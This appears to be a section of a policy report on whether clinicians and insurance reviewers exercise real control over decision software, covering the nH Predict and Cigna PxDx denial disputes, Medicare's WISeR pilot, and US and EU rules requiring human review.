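Insurers also employ clinicians to review software output, but these clinicians decide whether the insurer will pay for care. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, does this for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with earlier patients in a database to estimate, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital.

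In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the nH Predict software in place of doctors to deny care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. No court has yet tested the allegation that the software caused his coverage to end.

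*Denied by AI*, the health news outlet STAT's summary of its own investigation, reports that staff had an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who didn't keep close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

An overall target leaves little room for individual patients. If an employee manages 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1 percent margin is 8.5 days across all of them. If one patient needs ten extra days, the employee misses the target unless another patient leaves early.

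UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict software decides anything in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that its care coordinators, about 2,000 people who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. According to the company, only these directors issue denials, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It describes the software as a planning tool that helps coordinators prepare for a patient's discharge and choose dates for review.

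That reply addresses who makes the denial, but a coordinator's choices affect which cases reach the physicians. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it herself. If STAT's account is right, approving the week would count against her target, while referring the case would leave the decision to someone else. The medical director might be free to disagree with the software, but see the case only because the target discouraged the coordinator from approving the week.

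UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company must hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onwards. It must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code. The order doesn't decide whether the plaintiffs' claims are true.

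Federal law blocked most of the claims in the case. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a larger class, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

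### What successful appeals can show

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. If so, fewer than 1 in 500 denials were reversed. The other denials may have been sounder, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Or they may have been just as bad, since many sick people don't have the energy or help to appeal.

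Official figures raise similar doubts about naviHealth's decisions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Across all the insurers, patients appealed 18 percent of denials and won 95 percent of those appeals, so at least 17 percent of all denials were overturned.

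These figures are good evidence that many first decisions were wrong or rested on incomplete information, but weak evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the software for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. A company can also have high denial rates without an algorithm. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for either, and the magistrate judge found no evidence to the contrary.

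The court order also mentions a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate report covered other tools.

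Other insurers also used the software. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces STAT's account of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. The timing suggests that the insurer followed the prediction, though one match could be a coincidence.

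### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system is about how long doctors spent on each decision. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with those Cigna accepts for that test or treatment, and a company doctor signs off on the denials. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading* that doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The reported average was 1.2 seconds per denial.

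Cigna disputes this account. It has described PxDx as simple code-matching software, rather than AI, that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, though a patient can still receive a bill.

Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients suing Cigna in a federal court in California asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The request concerns who can join the lawsuit, and the central allegation remains unproven.

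If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it is strong evidence that doctors weren't reviewing individual patients, because nobody can read a medical record that fast. A doctor who signed a batch of 50 denials in one minute would average exactly 1.2 seconds each. The denials may still have been correct, since software that matches codes can correctly apply a policy that covers a test only for certain diagnoses. But in that case the software determined the outcome, and the doctor signed it without adding any review.

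A long review proves much less than a very short one, since a reviewer can study a file for ten minutes, conclude that the patient needs care, and still deny it because she is worried about her target.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

An insurer might defend its reviewers by showing that they sometimes reject the software's advice, and a critic might attack them for agreeing 99 percent of the time. Neither figure means much without knowing how often the software is wrong. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *f* the share of those that the reviewer accepts, as in the mammography discussion. If she accepts every correct recommendation, her agreement rate is

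(1 − *e*) + *e* × *f*

| Software's error rate (*e*) | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

The agreement rates of a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything differ by only two percentage points when the software is accurate, but by 30 points when it is poor. A very high agreement rate with poor software is therefore suspicious. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, just as frequently dismissing hospital alerts doesn't.

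To estimate *f*, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. Independent clinicians could judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, or the organisation could deliberately insert known errors. To distinguish automation bias from deference, someone would still have to ask the reviewer what she thought.

The same difficulty applies to naviHealth's reported 1 percent target. If patients' stays closely match the predictions, the software may be accurate or staff may be making the stays fit. Comparing stays before and after the company introduced the target would help separate these explanations. If the match was already close, the target probably changed little. If the match suddenly improved without any change in the patients or the software, that would suggest pressure on staff. The documents that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce go back far enough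 to allow this comparison.

### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, which means getting approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test is a six-year programme called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

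CMS had a serious problem with spending on skin substitutes, which are products used on wounds. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis that found average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83 percent of the spending on services that WISeR covers.

Six private companies, each in a different state, use AI to check requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS says the software can't make the final decision not to pay, and a licensed clinician must recommend it. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Federal and company officials estimate that 62 percent of Texas requests were approved on the first try, the newsletter reports. Some of the other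 38 percent may have lacked paperwork and been approved later.

CMS pays the vendors a percentage of the savings from denied Medicare claims, but says it will penalise inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to* reports that the share reached 25 percent, drawing on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The newsletter adds that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

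Whether the penalties remove that incentive depends on their size and on how many patients appeal. Suppose a vendor keeps 25 percent of the price of each service it wrongly denies, 18 percent of those patients appeal, as in the nursing-facility figures, and every appeal succeeds. If appeals are the only way to catch a wrongful denial, the penalty for each one reversed must exceed

(0.82 × 0.25) / 0.18 ≈ 1.14

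times the price of the service before wrongful denials lose the vendor money. The real appeal rate could be quite different, and CMS could audit decisions that nobody appeals. CMS has declined to publish the contracts, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. Nor does a vendor's payment formula show how it treats the clinicians it employs. They might receive a fixed salary and no target, or face pressure like that reported at naviHealth.

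Early data show that patients are receiving fewer of these services. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in the programme's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the programme, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

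The released records also show that in the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six vendors for information or a plan to correct problems, which included slow responses and technical failures. A slow system can reduce services simply by making doctors and patients wait, rather than by identifying waste.

Much of the burden of disagreeing with a denial falls on the doctors who treat these patients. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors in Washington describe long waits for approval, and appeals that can take weeks, for procedures they could once schedule immediately. They can skip the advance request, but then they risk being refused payment after they have provided the treatment. A doctor who expects a long dispute may stop recommending an injection that he thinks would help. His patient would then be part of the 15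 percent fall, even though no reviewer had denied her treatment.

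## Do laws that require a human decision give clinicians real control?

Legislators in the United States and Europe have responded to medical software by requiring that a person make the final decision, or at least be able to. Of the five conditions for real control, these laws do the most to secure access to the basis of a recommendation and authority to reject it. They do little to give clinicians time, and none of the laws discussed here adds protection against penalties for reasonably overriding a recommendation.

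### The US exemption for software that a professional can check

Medical software sold in the United States normally counts as a device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. Under the U.S. Code, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

- It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from monitors such as an electrocardiogram.
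- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

The independent review requirement matches one of the conditions for real control, which is that clinicians have access to the basis of the recommendation. But the exemption depends on the software's intended use, not on how clinicians actually use it. Software can be exempt even if no doctor ever opens the clear explanation its developer provides.

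The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, recommends telling the professional which inputs the software uses, how the developer built and tested it, how it performed in clinical studies, and what patient information is missing. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too, but they aren't binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible.

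The FDA also considers automation bias. It reasons that the bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. An alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. That classification lets the FDA require evidence that the alert works, but gives no extra authority to the nurse who receives it. The Nevada nurse whose supervisor told him to follow the sepsis protocol would have been in the same position with an FDA-cleared alert.

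In its examples of software for less urgent decisions, the FDA assumes that the professional has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. If a doctor saw 20 patients a day, received one recommendation for each, and took four minutes to review the basis of each recommendation, she would need 80 minutes a day. The exemption doesn't depend on whether her employer gives her that time.

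Some insurers' software may fall outside these requirements. The statute separately excludes software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", which includes determining eligibility for benefits and predicting future use of care from past claims. It is debatable whether this covers an insurer's forecast of a nursing-home stay, since an insurer isn't a health care facility. The classification matters because Congress let the FDA regulate exempt decision support software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after at least 30 days of public comment, but didn't let it do the same for administrative software.

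### The FDA's change of policy on risk scores

In 2022 the FDA held that software giving a patient's risk of a specific disease went beyond supporting a decision, and so was a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with little basis in the statute.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency deleted its statement about risk scores and did not seek public comment before the 6 January revision. The FDA still doesn't accept that such scores meet the criteria. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it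 calls "enforcement discretion".

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still be regulated if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency hasn't said how long a prediction period must be, and that it can withdraw its discretion later.

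The change may matter for opioid scores. One example of a device in the 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* was software that identified possible opioid addiction from medical information, family history, prescription patterns and location. The 2026 list of devices omits this example, but the agency could still treat such software as a device.

Like the permitted cardiovascular tool, NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score (ORS) uses ordinary records and doesn't predict an event within hours, but it would still have to allow independent review. NarxCare helps by showing the main factors behind a patient's score, but the FDA also recommends describing validation results so that professionals can judge how the software might perform for their own patients. Bamboo Health's published results conflict with one another. The comparison with the cardiovascular tool is only an inference,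 because the FDA rejected the first NarxCare petition without deciding whether the software is a device.

The 2026 guidance also lets developers give less detail about how software works, by summarising their general approach and putting the information most relevant to the decision first. A short explanation may well be more useful to a busy doctor than a long one. But a summary of the method wouldn't have helped the prescriber in the invented case, who needed to know that two colleagues' names had raised his patient's score. The guidance separately recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, which is the part useful to him.

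### A duty to look for discrimination

The federal regulation 45 CFR 92.210 prohibits hospitals, insurers, clinics and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including tools used to determine eligibility for care. It doesn't cover tools for scheduling or staffing.

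The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out two further duties. An organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS, the US health department, states in a letter that the rule doesn't require particular steps for identifying the risk.

These duties apply differently to different NarxCare scores. The ORS uses a patient's age and male gender as inputs, so a hospital that uses it has to consider whether those inputs could lead to discrimination. The Narcotic Score has no such inputs. A disabled patient might need more prescribers and pharmacies than other patients, and so get a higher Narcotic Score, but the duty to identify risky inputs wouldn't apply, because a count of pharmacies doesn't measure disability. In a legal challenge, she would have to rely on the general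 ban on discrimination.

The regulation was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025, a court had struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule insofar as they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The health department's June 2026 list of affected provisions did not include 92.210 (Federal Register, 2026).

Section 92.210 puts the duty on the organisation that uses the tool, while the other rules here depend on a person catching errors at the bedside. A large hospital can test a tool, change how staff use it or stop using it. A small practice has the same duty but can do much less about a vendor's formula. The rule doesn't give individual clinicians a right to override a tool, even one their employer has identified as risky.

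### The information that these rules need

A hospital needs to know a tool's inputs to look for risky ones, and a doctor needs similar information to review a recommendation independently. One source is the "model card", a standard description of an AI tool. Federal rules require developers of certified electronic records software to provide one when they supply an AI tool with that software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the card's contents, including the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation.

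In December 2025 the federal office that certifies this software proposed to abolish the requirement. The office said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for instance by removing deficient algorithms, according to Healthcare Dive. The requirement had been in effect for only about a year, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it failed. *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, published by Fenwick, gave August 2026 as the expected date for a final rule.

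Abolishing model cards wouldn't change the FDA exemption or section 92.210, but it would make both harder to use, because developers might not volunteer the information in them. According to The Regulatory Review, fewer than five percent of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial makeup of their data.

### Laws on insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets more specific requirements for the human reviewer. It covers insurers and health plans that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.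 The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

SB 1120 requires more than a signature. It sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer who signed a denial in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could not have considered any of the things the law requires reviewers to consider. The law would do less about the performance target that STAT reported at naviHealth, because it doesn't regulate such targets. A physician could read the whole file, have the competence and authority to approve more care, and still deny it because her employer counts approvals against her.

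Software may still approve care without a human, so the law adds a cost only to denials. If a physician's time costs the insurer $150 an hour and a proper review takes ten minutes, each denial costs $25. That might discourage an insurer from contesting a $20 test, but it won't affect its decision on a $10,000 nursing-home stay.

Other states word their laws differently. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". This could be stricter than California's law, because a reviewer who sees a prediction before denying care may have let the software make part of the decision. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

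State insurance laws also generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs, or the self-funded plans that cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. SB 1120 therefore wouldn't have protected the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit. Federal regulators told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that software could assist with coverage decisions, but that a predicted length of stay alone could not justify ending a patient's care.

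### The medical boards' position

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, adopted a policy that holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and for any harm that results. A physician who follows a recommendation should be ready to explain why. One who departs from it should document the reasons and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The policy isn't binding, but it indicates how boards may approach complaints.

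The policy discourages blind acceptance. It could raise *F*, the penalty for harm after following a score, because a doctor can't defend herself just by saying she followed the score. But it calls for written reasons only when she disagrees, which adds a little work to every override. It also suggests that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would fall below the standard of care. The opioid prescriber might think that either dose meets that standard but that keeping the current one is better for his patient. It isn't clear that this would be a good enough reason.

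The policy can also make doctors responsible without giving them more power. A hospital may choose the software, decide which scores trigger a warning and set the length of appointments, while the vendor controls the formula. The doctor who answers for the outcome may control none of these things, and the policy doesn't entitle her to see the formula, take longer over a case or refuse to use the tool. A medical board can discipline the doctors it licenses but generally has no authority over the vendor, so its focus on doctors is understandable. Even so, a doctor in this position is close to being a liability sink.

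It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for a decision made with software she chose freely, understands and could easily have questioned. It is much less fair if her employer requires her to use the software and measures how often she agrees with it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts duties on the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes most AI that helps to diagnose or treat patients, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

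- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these articles cover more of the conditions for real control than any of the American rules do. "Support" might include time, though the Act doesn't specify this.

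Naming automation bias in a law doesn't prevent it, however. A developer could try to comply by adding a warning to the screen and a paragraph to the manual. Flawed advice seems to have misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI.

The Act also doesn't require the person with authority to be the one treating the patient. A hospital could assign oversight of its sepsis alert to a senior doctor and leave the bedside nurse to follow a protocol for giving fluid. This might work well if the senior doctor were easy to reach. Otherwise, the nurse still couldn't stop the fluid, even though the hospital had formally assigned someone to oversee the alert.

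None of this is enforceable yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force. It postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to medical-device law that would stop these duties from applying directly to most devices.

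### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards, including the right to have a person review the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

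A doctor's signature seems to take a clinical decision outside Article 22, because it is no longer based solely on automated processing. European regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

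The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender usually could not.

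The same reasoning might apply to a clinical risk score, though this is an inference from a case about credit. Suppose a European company sold an overdose score like NarxCare's, and a clinic's doctors used it when setting opioid doses. A court would have to consider several points:

1. Automated processing. The company calculates the score from personal data without human involvement, just as SCHUFA did.
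2. Reliance. The patient would have to show that doctors draw strongly on the score. Suppose they cut the dose for 95 of 100 stable patients with high scores, but for only 20 of 100 similar patients whose scores they couldn't see. That would be good evidence. If they cut it for 90 of the second group, the doctors would mostly have made the same decision anyway.
3. Effect. Losing effective pain treatment seems at least as serious as losing a loan. But the ruling was about contracts, and a court might not extend it to a change of dose.
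4. Exceptions. The patient may have given explicit consent, or a national law may authorise the processing.

If the patient won on every point, the company would be responsible for an automated decision and would owe her the safeguards, including meaningful information about the logic involved. She might then learn that prescriptions from covering colleagues had raised her score. If the clinic had built the score itself, the gap that worried the Court would be smaller, because the same organisation would have the formula and make the decision.

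Unlike the American exemption, this approach depends on how strongly people rely on a score in practice, whatever its developer intended. Their reasons don't matter, so a doctor who believes the score and one who doubts it but follows it for fear of an investigation both count as drawing strongly on it. The ruling could therefore cover algorithmic deference as well as automation bias.

The protection in SCHUFA belongs to the patient. It wouldn't shield a doctor from a malpractice claim or a licensing complaint if he kept a patient's dose unchanged and she overdosed. A human review might not help her much either if the reviewer were another doctor with the same reasons to be afraid.

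### How the rules compare

| Rule | Access to the basis | Competence | Time | Authority | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption and guidance | Yes | Assumed | Excludes urgent uses, but ignores workload | Not addressed | No |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Indirectly, by making organisations examine inputs | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Patient's record, but not the software's logic | Yes | No minimum | Yes | No |
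| Medical boards' AI policy | Expected of the physician | Expected of the physician | Not addressed | Assumed | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes, for the assigned overseer | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Mainly for the patient | Through guidance | Not addressed | Through guidance | No |

The last column is the same in every row because a law that gives clinicians the authority to disagree with the score does not remove the penalties from courts, licensing boards, the DEA and employers. The opioid prescriber already had the authority to disagree.

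### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes flawed tools easier to adopt. He examined 41 policies on algorithms in government, many of which also apply outside government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though together they suggest that the person should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

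Green first argues that people are bad at checking algorithmic advice. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and their overrides have increased racial disparities. Green adds that institutions tend to adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people, and then ask those same people to check the predictions.

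Green also argues that policymakers approve tools they would otherwise question because they expect a person to catch the errors. If the person can't, requiring human review mainly protects whoever bought or sold the tool. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then blame the staff for trusting it when it fails. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

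The medical evidence supports a weaker version of the first step, which is that clinicians are unreliable checkers but do catch some errors. The intensive-care doctors rejected most of the unsafe doses, and the dermatologists rarely gave up a correct answer. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that people may do better if they record their own decision before seeing the software's. How much a person adds depends on the task, so a regulator can't assume either that oversight works or that it fails.

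The second step is stronger because it doesn't require people to fail every time. If a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and clinicians catch half of its errors, errors still go uncorrected in 5 percent of cases. A regulator that treats the clinician as a complete safeguard would ignore those errors, and might approve a tool it would otherwise have rejected. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the licence agreement helped protect the software company, which shows how responsibility can shift in the way Green describes.

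Green also finds a contradiction in some of these policies. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may never change a decision, there is no point in having it. The FDA exemption avoids this contradiction because a doctor can give a score some weight without relying primarily on it, as she might with a colleague's opinion. But nobody checks how much weight she gives it.

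Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He doesn't propose leaving decisions to the algorithm alone.

### What a named decision-maker preserves

Human oversight can be worth having even if it catches few errors, because a patient who disagrees with a decision needs someone to take it up with. A named doctor can hear new facts, give reasons and change the decision. A doctor hearing the invented patient's complaint could quickly find out why her record had three prescribers, which the scoring software would not check.

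Appeals provide some evidence for this, since Medicare Advantage insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that patients challenged. A promise of human judgment can also give patients a legal claim. The nH Predict lawsuit now depends mainly on such a promise and would be much weaker if UnitedHealth had told patients that software would decide.

But appeals help only those who make them, and Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review. By the time a reviewer reverses a decision, the patient may already have gone without care.

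A named decision-maker also doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. If the invented patient asked why her prescriber had cut her dose, he could point to the score without telling her he thought it was misleading. To answer honestly, he would have to admit that he was protecting himself, which he is unlikely to do while a licensing board might read his notes.

Accountability is the hardest of these benefits to defend, because it depends on what the named person could have done. A physician who had time to read the file can reasonably be held responsible for signing a denial unread. But if her employer gave her only seconds per case, blaming her leaves the employer free to give the next physician the same workload. The law could keep a named person to hear the patient's complaint while holding the organisation responsible for the workload it set.

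Green's argument and this reply are compatible. A patient may be better off with a doctor who can hear her objection, and a hospital may still be wrong to buy a poor tool assuming that the doctor will catch its mistakes.

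## What would let clinicians disagree when they should?

A clinician's disagreement helps a patient only when the clinician is right. The dermatologists who rarely took an AI's advice would have been more accurate if they had always followed it, so a rule that only made advice easier to reject wouldn't have helped their patients.

### When following the software is right

Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, she notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, she rejects bad outputs and accepts good ones so reliably that she and the system do better together than either would alone. The dermatologists fell well short of synergy, and so did the physicians who scored lower with GPT-4's help than GPT-4 did alone.

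A simple model shows how selective a clinician has to be. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she rejects, and *w* the share of correct ones she rejects. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, her overrides improve on the software's accuracy only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward would have stopped 83 percent of unsafe doses and 29 percent of safe ones. At those rates, overrides prevent more mistakes than they cause only if more than about 26 percent of the recommendations are unsafe. If 5 percent were unsafe, then for every 1,000 recommendations the doctors would stop about 42 unsafe doses and about 276 safe ones.

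Those mistakes aren't equally serious, however. Stopping a safe dose may only delay treatment, while an extreme overdose can kill. The doctors' overrides would still help patients if an unsafe dose did more than about seven times as much harm as a needless stop. A hospital therefore can't choose a target for overrides without knowing how accurate the software is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. But it can always try to raise *c* without raising *w*, so that clinicians disagree selectively.

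Another approach is to give the clinician better work to review. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient, and a primary care physician edits the draft and decides whether to send it.

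In 60 simulated consultations with actors, the final decisions were better when g-AMIE prepared the case than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians did so under the same restrictions. Reviewing a case also took physicians less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research. But the human groups were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. Because a physician reviewed every group's work, comparing the groups shows the value of a better draft but not how much the review added.

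### Protecting the clinician's own judgment

Hospitals can protect a clinician's judgment by having her record an opinion before she sees the software's advice, so that the advice can't influence her first view. The experiments in which clinicians answered first suggest that this helps them resist bad advice. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Recording first opinions would also let a hospital see when clinicians change their minds.

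The main objection to answering first is that it takes time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and spends an extra minute on each loses an hour and forty minutes. A hospital could reduce that time by asking for first opinions only in a random sample of cases, or only where a mistake would be serious. The dermatologists who answered first also resisted good advice as firmly as bad advice.

Clinicians may also not know how much a warning means, and showing them the software's error rate addresses that problem. A prescriber would learn more from a screen that showed how many of every 1,000 patients with a given score had overdosed, and over what period, than from a precision figure like Bamboo's. But he can't tell from an average whether the score is wrong for the patient in front of him. Seeing a high error rate might make him reject more advice of every kind, which raises *w* along with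 *c*. The figure also has to come from patients like his own, and small clinics may not have enough of them to measure it.

Auditing cases in which clinicians accept the software's recommendation, as well as those in which they override it, can remove the impression that agreement is always safe. But sampling the agreements at random is inefficient. If staff accept 900 recommendations and 27 are wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain fewer than one error on average. Auditors would find more by choosing cases in which the clinician's first opinion differed from the software's, or in which the patient later did badly. The objection is that audits take experts away from patients and give staff a new reason to make defensive decisions if managers use the results to punish them.

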